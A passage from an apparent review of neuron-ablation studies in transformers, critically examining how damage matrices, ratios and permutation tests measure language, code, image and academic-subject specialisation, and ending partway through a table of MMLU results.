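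A higher score does not always mean a more specific set of neurons. In the base model, ablating the Vietnamese set did 1.4 times as much damage to Vietnamese as to the next worst affected language. In the chat model the ratio was 4.1, yet the score fell from 0.47 to 0.43 because the loss on Vietnamese was a little smaller. It is better to report precision and recall separately.

### Ratios and differences

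Armstrong and colleagues summarise a matrix by dividing the mean of its diagonal cells by the mean of its off-diagonal cells. Their highest ratio is 595:1, for languages and code in Mistral-7B. The table gives the two means behind each ratio, in nats, and their difference.

| Model | Diagonal mean | Off-diagonal mean | Size of the ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 | about 150 | 1.83 |
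| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 | 37 | 2.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 | 595 | 3.36 |

Mistral's ratio is so high mainly because its off-diagonal mean is almost zero. Its diagonal mean is only about one and a half times Llama's, but its ratio is sixteen times as large. Llama's ratio is −37 because its off-diagonal mean is negative, but Armstrong and colleagues drop the sign and report 37:1. The negative mean shows that ablating another domain's neurons was, on average, less harmful than ablating random ones. That is good evidence of separation, but it gives Llama the weakest ratio of the three.

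A slightly different control could change the ratio dramatically. If the random set's average NLL in Mistral had been 0.005 nats lower, both means would be 0.005 higher and the ratio would be about 307. If it had been 0.005 nats higher, the ratio would be about 3,400, and at 0.010 nats higher, the ratio would be negative. The difference between the two means would be the same in every case, because the control cancels out.

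The same problem affects comparisons between domains. When Han and colleagues ablated neurons selected for one language task, accuracy fell by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by 0.46 on reasoning tasks, a ratio of 44. For formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and code, the corresponding losses were 32.0 and 3.0 points, a ratio of only 10.6. Language looks four times as specialised by this measure, although the difference between the losses is larger for formal reasoning (29 points against 20). If both off-domain losses had been one point higher, the ratios would have been 14 and 8. Ablating the language neurons does less damage to other tasks, but the factor of four doesn't reliably measure how much less, so the two losses are more informative than any ratio.

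Errors in a ratio are also hard to spot when the numbers behind it are missing. For academic subjects, Armstrong and colleagues report that no model's ratio exceeds 2.4, with diagonal means between 0.121 and 0.181 and off-diagonal means between 0.031 and 0.076. But the model with the off-diagonal mean of 0.031 has a diagonal mean of at least 0.121, so its ratio must be at least 3.9. Either one of these figures is wrong or they calculated the ratio another way.

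Differences of means can also mislead when the diagonal is very uneven. Mistral's diagonal mean of 3.37 nats includes 8.58 for Chinese, so the other three domains average only 1.6. Similarly, Han and colleagues report an average within-domain loss of 25.9 points, but about two thirds of the task pairs in that average come from formal reasoning, which has 20 of their 46 tasks. If each of the four domains counts equally, the average is 19.1 points.

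**The specificity gap.** Li and Subramani use a difference that works down a column. For each task, they take the loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own set and subtract the average loss from ablating each of the other tasks' sets. Applied to Le and Li's raw losses, the gap for Vietnamese is

14.9 − (9.1 + 3.8) / 2 = 8.4 points.

The gap is 4.6 points for English and −5.1 for Chinese. It remains stable when the other sets do little damage. If all rows share one random control, subtracting that control doesn't change the gap.

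The average can hide one other set that does a lot of damage. English has a gap of 4.6 points even though ablating the Vietnamese set reduces English performance almost as much as ablating the English set, because the weak Chinese set lowers the average. Subtracting the largest loss caused by another set, instead of the average, leaves a gap of only 0.3 points. The gap also doesn't measure how a set affects other tasks, so the rows still need checking.

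The specificity gap helps distinguish parts that matter for one task from parts that matter for many, which a random control alone can't do. Li and Subramani selected attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks instead of neurons, and found that ablating a task's own set reduced accuracy far more than ablating a matched random set. With one of their two selection methods, the extra loss averaged 56% of the intact model's accuracy. But the specificity gap was just 0.7 points because ablating the sets for other tasks did nearly as much damage, so the selected parts were important but not specific to a task.

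### Testing whether the pattern could be chance

A *permutation test* estimates how often a matrix would look this diagonal if the domain labels were unrelated to the damage. Han and colleagues have several tasks in each domain, so their matrix has a row and a column for every task, with 2,070 cells off the diagonal. They calculate the average loss for pairs of tasks in the same domain, minus the average for pairs from different domains. Then they shuffle the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculate this difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. It was below 0.0001 in each of their six models.

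Shuffling the labels of whole tasks is better than treating the 2,070 cells as independent results, because it keeps each row and column together. All 45 cells in a row come from ablating the same set of neurons, so a destructive set raises all of them. A fragile task raises its whole column.

The test can also show that the evidence behind a large ratio is weak. Ablating social-reasoning neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, a ratio of 4.0. Physical reasoning had nearly the same ratio, 3.9. But the p-value for the row comparison was 0.021 for physical reasoning and 0.074 for social reasoning, and for the column comparison it was 0.027 and 0.146. The evidence for separate social-reasoning neurons is therefore weaker, although the average losses show a similar pattern.

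A permutation test needs more than a few domains with one test each. There are only six ways to match Le and Li's three sets to three languages. The correct matching gives the largest total loss, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Four domains would lower that minimum to 1/24, or about 0.04. Adding several different tests for each language would help much more.

A small p-value shows that the domain labels matter, but not that the domains are separate. Han and colleagues' top-5% sets also passed the test, even though ablating them heavily damaged other domains.

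### Why accuracy and NLL matrices don't compare

A multiple-choice test can't measure further damage once a model is guessing, because more damage won't lower its expected accuracy. After losing its "Vietnamese" neurons, Llama 2 fell 14.9 points on the Vietnamese test, from 37.2% to 22.3%. Guessing has an expected score of 25%, so only 12.2 of those points were above the guessing level. A model can score below that level by chance, or because it keeps choosing a letter that is rarely correct.

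Different starting points also affect comparisons along a row. The intact model scored 20.8 points above guessing in English, 12.2 in Vietnamese and 9.7 in Chinese. Ablating the English set removed 53% of that margin in English, 75% in Vietnamese and 69% in Chinese, so English lost the most points but the smallest share of its margin.

Li and Subramani partly correct for this by expressing losses as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy, but this doesn't account for guessing. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 100% on addition and by 55% to 72% on three multiple-choice tasks. The intact model scored about 57%, 82% and 100% on those three tasks, so a drop to the 25% expected from guessing would be a loss of 56%, 70% and 75% respectively. The ablated model may therefore have been close to guessing on all three. Addition has no answer options to guess from,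 so its accuracy could fall to zero. The apparent difference between addition and the other tasks may come entirely from the test format.

The opposite problem arises when a task starts near the guessing level. The same model scored 51% on a logic task with two possible answers. No ablation could have lowered that score much, so a cell near zero for this task is not evidence that the ablated neurons are unimportant.

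NLL has no upper limit, and it can detect damage that accuracy misses. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.4, and the three wrong answers get 0.2 each. NLL rises by 0.81 nats, but the model still chooses the right answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. If a further ablation lowers the right answer to 0.24 and raises one wrong answer to 0.26, NLL rises by only another 0.51 nats, but the model now gets the question wrong. Accuracy can therefore miss a large loss when the model starts out confident and overstate a small one when two answers are close.

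Armstrong and colleagues contrast languages with academic subjects, but they measure damage in nats for languages and by accuracy for subjects. A ratio of 595 between diagonal and off-diagonal losses would be almost impossible to reach with accuracy. A model that starts at 60% on four-option questions can lose only 35 points before it is guessing, so the off-diagonal losses would have to average about 0.06 points. The subject matrices might still be much less diagonal than the language matrices, but we can't tell from the two ratios by how much.

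Measuring the NLL of the correct answer on the subject questions would put both matrices in the same unit, but their values still wouldn't be fully comparable. The language figure is an average over every token of a passage, including many that are easy to predict, while the subject figure would come from a single answer token. Languages also differ in how many tokens they need for the same sentence, so equal losses per token can add up to different losses per sentence.

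## Results for languages, code and images

The test works best on languages. When Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one language, the model got much worse at predicting that language and barely changed on the others. In experiments on code and images, there is more overlap between domains. Even for languages, the size of the damage depends on whether the model is predicting text, writing it or answering questions about it.

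### English, Spanish, Chinese and code

Armstrong and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They call their four domains "language and modality" domains, but the only modality among them is program code. All three models process only text, so the experiment gives no evidence about images or sound.

About 2,860 neurons in Qwen (1.14%), 1,490 in Llama (0.65%) and 3,850 in Mistral (0.84%) had a domain share above 0.60. The researchers then zeroed the top 2% of neurons for each domain. The damage matrices show that zeroing each set mainly harmed its own domain. The average increase in NLL there, relative to zeroing a random set, ranged from 1.82 nats in Qwen to 3.37 in Mistral.

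The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral, where zeroing the Chinese set raised NLL by 8.58 nats on Chinese text and 0.013 on English text. Perplexity is e raised to the NLL, so this multiplied perplexity by about 5,300 on Chinese and 1.013 on English.

A small part of the Chinese set does most of this damage, as the results for sets of different sizes show.

| Share of Mistral's neurons zeroed | Number of neurons | Rise in Chinese NLL, relative to a random set |
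|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,293 | 6.09 |
| 2% | 9,175 | 8.58 |
| 5% | about 22,900 | 9.03 |
| 20% | about 91,750 | about 9.4 |

The last value follows from a statement that the damage at 2% is 91.6% of the damage at 20%. Across all domains and models, Armstrong and colleagues report the damage at 2% as about 94% of the maximum in their list of contributions, but as 72% on average in their results section. The lower figure is more plausible because Chinese, which has one of the steepest curves in Mistral, reaches only 91.6%, and English has the shallowest curve in every model.

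The remaining neurons may still matter for Chinese even though the curve flattens at the end. Each value is the damage from zeroing the selected neurons minus the damage from zeroing an equally large random set, and zeroing a random 20% of a model's neurons probably does a lot of harm. The total damage could keep rising while the difference stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that larger models depend more on their language neurons, since the average damage rises from the smallest model to the largest. But the three models come from three different developers, and three unrelated numbers would be in rising order by chance one time in six. The contrast is greatest for Chinese, where zeroing 0.5% of neurons does 6.09 nats of damage in Mistral and only 0.57 in Qwen. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, presumably trained it on far more Chinese, which might have given it more redundant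 ways of processing the language. Comparing several sizes of one model family would help separate the effect of size from that of training.

The selected neurons are scattered within each layer. The researchers looked for groups of 128 neighbouring neurons that contained no selected ones, since these could be compressed without changing the language neurons. They found none. This matters for compression but has little bearing on modularity, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged.

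### Language neurons in earlier models

In 2024, Tang and colleagues zeroed the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. Ablating one language's neurons mostly harmed performance in that language, and they found similar patterns in OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. The main exceptions involved related languages. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, and ablating either language's neurons harmed the other. Ablating French neurons also harmed Spanish.

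They then tested the largest LLaMA-2 model (70 billion parameters) on open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how much each ablation lowered the grades compared with the random control.

| Ablated set | Loss on its own language | Largest loss on another language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.72 | 0.86 (Indonesian) |
| French | 1.72 | 1.06 (Spanish) |
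| Spanish | 1.34 | 1.65 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 0.79 | 1.03 (French) |
| Indonesian | 1.58 | 1.12 (French) |
| Japanese | 1.15 | 1.05 (Indonesian) |

Each language's grade fell most when its own set was zeroed, but zeroing the Spanish or Vietnamese set lowered the French grade more than the grade for the set's own language. The grades are also noisy. Zeroing the random set raised the Indonesian grade by 0.26, so the gap between 1.15 and 1.05 in the Japanese row may be noise. The written answers give some evidence of specialised neurons, but the separation is much weaker than Armstrong and colleagues found for predicting text.

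Tang and colleagues also tried the reverse of ablation. LLaMA-2 often answered questions in the wrong language, so they raised each language neuron's activation to its usual level for the language they wanted. The proportion of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. The grades for content changed much less, rising from 4.16 to 4.28 for Indonesian and falling slightly for Vietnamese.

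Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, used a similar intervention. They measured how well each neuron's average output separated texts in one language from texts in five others. For each language, they took the 1,000 neurons whose output was most reliably high on its texts and the 1,000 whose output was most reliably low, and fixed each neuron at its median value for that language. They then had the model write 100 texts without a prompt. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, the share of texts in German rose from 0% to 95%. Averaged over six languages, the share in the target language rose from 9% to 88%.

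The low neurons also mattered. In the BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, forcing only the high neurons reduced the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 1%, while forcing only the low ones raised it to 89%. Selecting only neurons with high activations on Chinese would have missed the ones with the largest effect here.

The intervention was much weaker in Llama 2 7B, where the average rose only from 14.5% to 35.7%. That could be because 2,000 neurons make up 0.9% of XGLM-564M's units but only 0.15% of Llama's. (Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million units in Llama 2 7B, nearly four times as many as Tang and colleagues, so they must include units outside the intermediate layer.) Forcing neurons to particular values also shows only that they can make a model write German. The model may be able to write German without them, which is what ablation tests.

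### Culture neurons

Language neurons could reflect more than vocabulary and grammar, since texts in different languages also differ in what they are about. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) tried to separate culture from language. They collected 69 datasets of proverbs, social norms, survey statements, literature and other material from six cultures, each paired with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They selected culture neurons by applying the LAPE formula to cultures instead of languages, then removed any that LAPE had also picked as language neurons on Wikipedia text. They call the remaining neurons, on average 57% of the culture neurons, "pure" culture neurons.

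Researchers zeroed culture neurons in four models and measured perplexity on separate cultural texts. Zeroing the neurons for one culture mostly raised perplexity on that culture's texts, while zeroing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. The pure culture neurons accounted for about 76% of the damage from zeroing the full culture sets.

This is good evidence that the selected neurons help to predict the texts in each collection, but weaker evidence that they represent culture. Each culture has its own language, and the subtraction removes only neurons that passed LAPE's threshold on Wikipedia. A neuron for informal German, dialect or dialogue would rarely be active on encyclopaedia articles, so it would remain after the subtraction and count as a German culture neuron. A stronger test would use cultural material written in another language, such as Persian proverbs in English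 translation. If removing the Persian culture neurons raised perplexity there too, it would be much harder to explain them as neurons for a style of Persian. Namazifard and Galke measured only perplexity, so it isn't clear whether removing the neurons makes a model worse at answering questions about a culture.

Studies differ on where language neurons are. Tang and colleagues found them concentrated at both ends of LLaMA-2 70B. Of roughly 23,000 language neurons, about 7,000 were in the second layer, about 100 were in each layer from the fifth to the 47th, and over 1,000 were in each of the last four layers. Armstrong and colleagues found Spanish and Chinese neurons mainly in the final layers, with English and code neurons spread evenly. They suggest that instruction training merges the early language processing into parts of the model that all languages share.

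Namazifard and Galke used LAPE, as Tang and colleagues did, on what they describe as pretrained models. They found that the number of language neurons peaked at both ends of Llama 2 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B had them almost entirely in the upper layers. If these were the versions without instruction training, that training can't explain the difference. More multilingual training data in the newer models seems a better explanation, although the models differ in many other ways too.

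### Predicting a language and answering questions in it

Ablating language neurons can make a model much worse at predicting text in a language while hardly affecting its answers to exam questions in that language. LAPE neurons are the clearest example. Removing one language's LAPE neurons from Llama 2 raised perplexity mostly in that language, but when Le and Li zeroed LAPE neurons in Llama 2 7B, no score on their three multiple-choice tests fell by more than 1.2 points.

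Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy depend on different parts of the model's output. To predict the next word w of a Chinese text, the model has to give a high probability to Chinese in general and to the right word within Chinese. The surprise at that word is the sum of two parts:

−log p(w) = −log P(Chinese) − log p(w | Chinese).

P(Chinese) is the total probability of all tokens that could continue the text in Chinese, and p(w | Chinese) is the probability of w among those tokens.

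Suppose some neurons in the last layers only raise the logits of all Chinese tokens by 5, and the intact model gives Chinese tokens a total probability of 0.98. Removing the neurons divides the odds of a Chinese token by e⁵, or about 148, which lowers the total probability to 0.25. NLL rises by ln(0.98/0.25), or about 1.4 nats, on every Chinese token, although the model still ranks these tokens in the same order. On multiple-choice questions in Chinese, the model gets the same questions right as before, because it only has to compare the letters A, B, C and D, which aren't Chinese tokens and keep the same logits.

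One could therefore find out what a language set does by measuring the two parts of the NLL separately. If nearly all the damage is in the first part, the neurons mainly control which language the model writes. Damage to the second part would mean the model has also become worse at choosing words. Armstrong and colleagues report only the total, so their 8.58 nats could come from either part.

The final layers turn the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token, so language neurons concentrated there might help the model write a language more than understand it. An answer quoted by Tang and colleagues fits this view. They zeroed LLaMA-2 70B's neurons for Simplified Chinese, then asked it in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Mount Everest. The model responded in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English, but it still described a climber's excitement at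 the summit, so it had understood the question well enough to answer it.

If this view is right, neurons that bring text from many languages into a shared form should matter more for understanding. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* tested such neurons, which it calls Type-1. Ablating the top 1,000 clearly lowered scores on factual questions and on an exam in several languages. Ablating 1,000 random neurons from the same layers made almost no difference, so general fragility in those layers can't explain the loss.

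But dividing neurons into early ones for reading and late ones for writing is too simple. Llama 2 7B has LAPE neurons in its bottom layers, and Le and Li saw almost no loss on reading tests and exams when they zeroed the whole LAPE set. Early neurons can evidently be specific to a language without being needed to understand it. However, scores on some of those tests could not have dropped much, since the intact model was only 10 to 12 points above guessing in Chinese and Vietnamese.

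Ablating language neurons chosen in other ways does impair understanding. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaced the activations of single-language neurons with their averages over other languages, and tested the models on Belebele, which has 900 questions per language. Accuracy in the target language fell by roughly 5 points, from about 47% in Llama-3.1-8B and 45% in SmolLM3-3B, which removed 22% and 27% of their respective margins above guessing. No other language lost more than 2.4 points. On school mathematics problems in five languages, the damage was also greatest in the target language.

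An average loss of 5 points is modest, but it shows that some language neurons affect more than the choice of output language. The average includes languages with very small sets, such as the 27 Chinese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, so it may understate the effect for languages with larger sets. Ablating a Vietnamese set that Le and Li selected using relevance scores reduced performance more on the same test, though it also harmed English.

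Mathematics problems with written answers can test language and mathematical ability at once. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if the number is right and the model responds in the right language. A model that solved every problem but switched to English would score zero. The paper found that ablating single-language neurons together with neurons shared by a few languages did more damage than ablating the single-language neurons alone, but this measure doesn't show whether the model lost the language or the mathematics.

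*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) changed the activations of language neurons and fine-tuned them, then tested models on XNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These changes generally did not improve cross-lingual transfer. This is also some evidence that language neurons do not hold most of a model's understanding of a language, since adjusting them would otherwise have been a promising way to improve it.

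Cui and colleagues used a measure that doesn't require the model to generate text. They took existing brain recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French, and tried to predict the brain activity from the activations in a model's final layer. Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language made these predictions worse mostly for listeners of that language. After the ablation, the three languages still formed separate clusters in the model's activations, so the language of a text could still be decoded. However, the final layer is the layer closest to the model's output, and the ablation removed weights instead of neurons.

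The late Spanish and Chinese sets in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment probably serve writing more than understanding, but they didn't test this, since they measured only text prediction for those languages. A direct test would ask the model questions in Chinese and ablate the neurons only while it reads each question, then only while it writes each answer. If the neurons serve writing, ablating them during reading should do little harm.

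### Code

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned coding neurons while trying to preserve performance on the Pile, a large collection of general text from which they had filtered out most of the code. In OPT-6.7B, they could reduce accuracy by about 80% on code while reducing it by 20% on general text. Pruning less reduced accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text.

Ablation that raised perplexity 64-fold on code also doubled it on the Pile. Loss rose by 4.2 nats on code and 0.7 nats on other text, so the separation is real but incomplete. Some of the increase on other text may come from code that the filter missed, because the Pile includes discussions of programming as well as program files.

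The separation also varied between model families. Across 50 steps of pruning, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 60 percentage points in OPT-1.3B, 58 in RoBERTa, 52 in Galactica-1.3B and 46 in Pythia-1.4B. Only Pythia was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. This surprised them because they had expected dropout to spread each ability over redundant neurons. However, Pythia also differs from the others in its training data and design, so testing this explanation would require training the same model with and without dropout.

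Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. This matches the results for related human languages such as French and Spanish. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to individual programming languages in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and warned that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

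*Modularity in Transformers* repeated the pruning in Mistral 7B, stopping when next-token accuracy on code had fallen to about 78% of its original value. Accuracy on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, fell to 86% of its original value. On emails, books, legal texts, scientific papers and other collections, it stayed between 93% and 99%. So removing code neurons lowers accuracy on other text roughly in proportion to how much code that text probably contains, and also slightly lowers accuracy on text in general.

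**Code neurons and mathematics.** Armstrong and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Neurons zeroed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
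| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Compared with zeroing the random set, zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 17.3 points in Qwen, 24.0 in Llama and 16.0 in Mistral. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on code neurons, even though the problems are in English.

The test used only 150 problems, so a score near 35% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to 5.5. This is enough to explain the changes of 5 to 8 points in the random row, where scores rose in one model and fell in the other two. The losses from zeroing the code set are much larger, at 12.0, 32.0 and 22.7 points relative to the intact models, or three to six standard errors. Zeroing the code neurons therefore very likely harms mathematics, though the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

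It is less certain that the harm is specific to code neurons. In Llama, zeroing the English set lowered the mathematics score by 13.3 points relative to zeroing random neurons, and zeroing the Chinese set lowered it by 10.0. Mathematics may be easy to disrupt in this model, because a solution takes many steps and one mistake can spoil the answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to Chinese mathematics in Llama's training data, which they only presume was there. If they were right, Qwen should also have shown a large loss, since it probably saw the most Chinese mathematics of the three models, but it lost only 1.3 points.

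The code neurons may also be less specific to programming than their name suggests. The researchers compared programming exercises with encyclopaedia articles and translated sentences, which probably contain fewer digits, operators and brackets. A neuron that handles numbers would then get a high code share, and removing it would harm arithmetic. Adding a domain full of figures but without code, such as financial tables, would show how many of the neurons respond to numbers in general.

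*Modularity in Transformers* found much less damage to mathematics after removing code neurons from Mistral. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy in elementary and high-school mathematics stayed at 94% of its original level, and accuracy in abstract algebra rose to 118%. The rise is probably noise, because the percentages in the abstract algebra row all fit an original score of 28 out of 100, which is close to guessing, and 118% of that is only five more correct answers. The difference from the GSM8K result may come from the amount of code ability removed, the choice of neurons or the test format, since the multiple-choice questions did not require the model to write out a calculation.

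### Images

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, so it has the same kind of feed-forward neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots used selective pruning to remove single classes from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to 0%, while average accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. Accuracy on mushrooms fell from 94.7% to 3.0%, with a similarly small loss on the other classes. A model retrained without the removed class had similar results, scoring about 90% on the rest. Pochinkov and Schoots also found that birds were easy to separate from everything else in ImageNet, a larger collection.

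The average over the other classes could hide a large loss on one of them. If one related class lost 40 points and the other 98 lost nothing, the average over all 99 would drop by 0.4 points.

*Modularity in Transformers* removed the neurons selected for each of CIFAR-100's 20 broader categories, one category at a time, and measured the damage to the others. Removing the neurons for insects also harmed other invertebrates, and accuracy on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles fell together. Removing one category's neurons could harm a second category more than removing the second's harmed the first. The selected sets averaged 12.5% of the vision model's neurons, compared with 3.4% for text domains in Mistral, but the targets differed. The target was a 50% or 80% loss of accuracy for images and a 20% loss for text.

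The damage was fairly selective when the researchers aimed for a 50% loss on the chosen category, but much less selective when they aimed for 80%. They suggest that the attention blocks, which they left intact, still supplied enough information to recognise the category. Reaching the target then meant deleting more and more neurons that other categories used.

Some of the overlap between categories doesn't depend on training, since many pairs that shared neurons in the trained model also shared them in a copy with random weights. An untrained network can respond to the blue water in photographs of both dolphins and sharks without having learned that both are sea animals. Training changed some of the overlaps in ways that reflect meaning. For example, the two vehicle categories overlapped little in the random network and much more in the trained one. Testing the pruned model on images with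 the backgrounds removed would help show how much of the shared damage comes from similar scenery.

Categories of text can also be confused with superficial features. In Mistral, removing the neurons for philosophy papers cut accuracy on the proceedings of the European Parliament to 44% of its original level, while removing the neurons for the proceedings themselves cut it only to 78%. The proceedings are in many European languages and some philosophy papers aren't in English, so the most likely explanation is that the "philosophy" set contains many neurons for French or German.

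In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text, removing the five neurons mentioned earlier broke the model for every object category tested. This is evidence that the categories depend on shared neurons, but other neurons could still matter for only one category. To find those, researchers would need to exclude the shared neurons first and then build a damage matrix with a row and a column for each category.

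## Results for academic subjects

The main negative result for domain-specific neurons comes from academic subjects. Armstrong and colleagues tested the same three models on exam questions and found no neuron that responds mainly to one subject. They describe the subject damage matrices as flat, but their numbers show some selectivity. Other researchers have reported neurons for subjects, tasks or single facts, and the value of those reports depends largely on whether the researchers measured the damage to everything else.

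### The subject experiment

Armstrong and colleagues sorted questions into four categories, three of them drawn from MMLU. Quantitative reasoning includes mathematics, physics and formal logic. The biomedical category includes anatomy, biology, chemistry and clinical knowledge, and the third category covers the humanities and social sciences, from history and law to economics. The fourth category, elementary science, uses school science questions from ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. They list 600 questions from MMLU and 225 from each of the other two datasets, which adds up to 1,050, but they give the total as 1,017. They scored each model on the probabilities it gave to the answer letters.

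None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.60 for any subject. The 99th percentile of shares was at most 0.388, and a neuron at that level is about 1.9 times as active on its top subject as on the average of the other three. For languages and code, around 1% of neurons had shares above 0.60.

A linear classifier could still identify the subject from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy. By a rough calculation, recognising the source of a question could explain only part of this accuracy. Assuming the same mix of questions, even a classifier that labelled all 450 elementary science questions correctly would need to label at least 74% of the MMLU questions correctly to reach 85% overall. Guessing among three equally common categories would give 33%. The activations therefore carry information about the subject, which isn't surprising because questions on different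 subjects use different words.

### Are the damage matrices flat?

When the researchers zeroed the top 2% of neurons for each subject, the mean loss on the diagonal was between 0.121 and 0.181 "accuracy points", depending on the model, and the mean loss off the diagonal was between 0.031 and 0.076. These are almost certainly fractions, so the diagonal losses are 12 to 18 percentage points and the others 3 to 8. (If they were percentage points, the average loss would be about one question in 700, which wouldn't fit the general disruption that the researchers describe.)

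These losses are already net of a random control, so a diagonal mean of 12 points or more is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of this result as "functional indifference". It also conflicts with the statement that the subject damage curves can't be told apart from random ablation at any set size. A ratio of 2.4 between the two means, the highest reported, shows some selectivity, though little compared with the language results. Han and colleagues count a within-domain loss of 16.0 points for physical reasoning, about four times the loss elsewhere, as evidence of specialisation.

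Armstrong and colleagues report that the diagonal and off-diagonal losses are of comparable size in the quantitative, biomedical and humanities rows. They also report that the elementary science set does more damage than the others in every column, without a concentrated loss on its own subject. These descriptions don't fit the means very well. The diagonal mean exceeds the off-diagonal mean by at least 12.1 − 7.6 = 4.5 points in every model. This gap equals the average, across the four sets, of the damage each set does to its own subject minus its average damage to the other three. If that difference is zero for elementary science, it must average at least (4 × 4.5) / 3 = 6 points for the other three sets.

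A 6-point difference in a single cell could easily be noise, since an accuracy near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. An average difference of 6 points over three sets, in each of three models, is harder to dismiss as noise, though the models answered the same questions and so aren't fully independent tests.

The researchers explain the elementary science row by the content of the questions, which rely on general English vocabulary and common sense that the other subjects also need. This is plausible. They add that the set can't be selective because it contains no neuron above 0.60, but the same is true of the other three sets, so this can't explain why elementary science differs. Ablating this set and measuring prediction on ordinary English prose would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, prediction should get worse there too.

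### How the subject test differs from the language test

The two experiments used the same models, scoring formula and number of domains. They differed in several other ways besides the domains.

| | Languages and code | Academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Text for scoring neurons | Running text or code | Exam questions without their answer options |
| Amount of text | 96 segments of 512 tokens per domain | About 200 questions for each MMLU category and 450 for elementary science |
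| Test of damage | Predicting every token of the same kind of text | Choosing a letter, with the options present |
| Unit | Nats per token | Accuracy |

If a question averages 50 tokens, each MMLU category had about 10,000 tokens, a fifth as many as each language. Less text makes the scores noisier, which matters more when the true differences between subjects are small. Omitting the answer options during scoring also makes it harder to find the neurons that matter for a subject.

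Armstrong and colleagues also appear to have selected and tested neurons on the same questions, since they describe one pool and mention no separate test set. This could have made the subject sets look more specific than they are. The problem is bigger here than for languages because a few repeated words can have a large effect on a small sample. For example, a neuron might rest at 0.01 and reach 5 on only 18 of 10,000 biomedical tokens because several questions mention the same disease. Its biomedical share would be 0.39, enough to put it in the top 1%. Removing it might hurt performance on those questions without affecting the rest of biology. Some of the 12 to 18 points may come from such neurons.

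A like-for-like test would use running text for both. The researcher could take 96 segments of 512 tokens from textbooks in each subject, preferably from one publisher so that the style is similar, and measure NLL on textbooks that were not used to select neurons. Namazifard and Galke have used perplexity in this way for texts from different cultures.

Even then, the damage would probably be much smaller for subjects than for languages. *DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a small language model built with a separate module, or expert, for each domain. Each expert is a block of feed-forward weights trained only on its domain. Removing the medical expert raised perplexity on medical text from 12.4 to 18.6, an increase of 0.41 nats. A model trained from scratch without medical text had a perplexity of 21.9, only 0.57 nats above the full model. Most of what it takes to predict a medical paper is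 ordinary English, which a model can learn from other text. Someone who expected removing a biology module to do as much damage as the 8.58 nats for Chinese in Mistral would therefore fail to recognize a real one.

### Physics, chemistry and biology in Mistral

*Modularity in Transformers* comes closer to such a test, and its results support the existence of subject neurons much more strongly. The researchers used an earlier version of the Mistral-7B model that Armstrong and colleagues tested. They selected neurons that were more active on physics, chemistry or biology instruction data than on the Pile, and removed enough to lower next-token accuracy on that subject by about 20%.

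The losses on the diagonal are therefore fixed in advance, so the evidence is in the other cells. Removing the physics neurons lowered accuracy by 4% on chemistry text and 2% on biology text. Removing the chemistry neurons lowered accuracy by 2% on physics text and did not lower it on biology text. Removing the biology neurons lowered accuracy by 2% on physics text and 4% on chemistry text.

The researchers then tested the pruned models on MMLU exams, which they hadn't used to select the neurons. The table shows each pruned model's accuracy as a percentage of the intact model's.

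| MMLU exam | Physics neurons removed | Chemistry neurons removed | Biology neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics | 85 | 98 | 108 |
| College physics | 73 | 100 | 90 |
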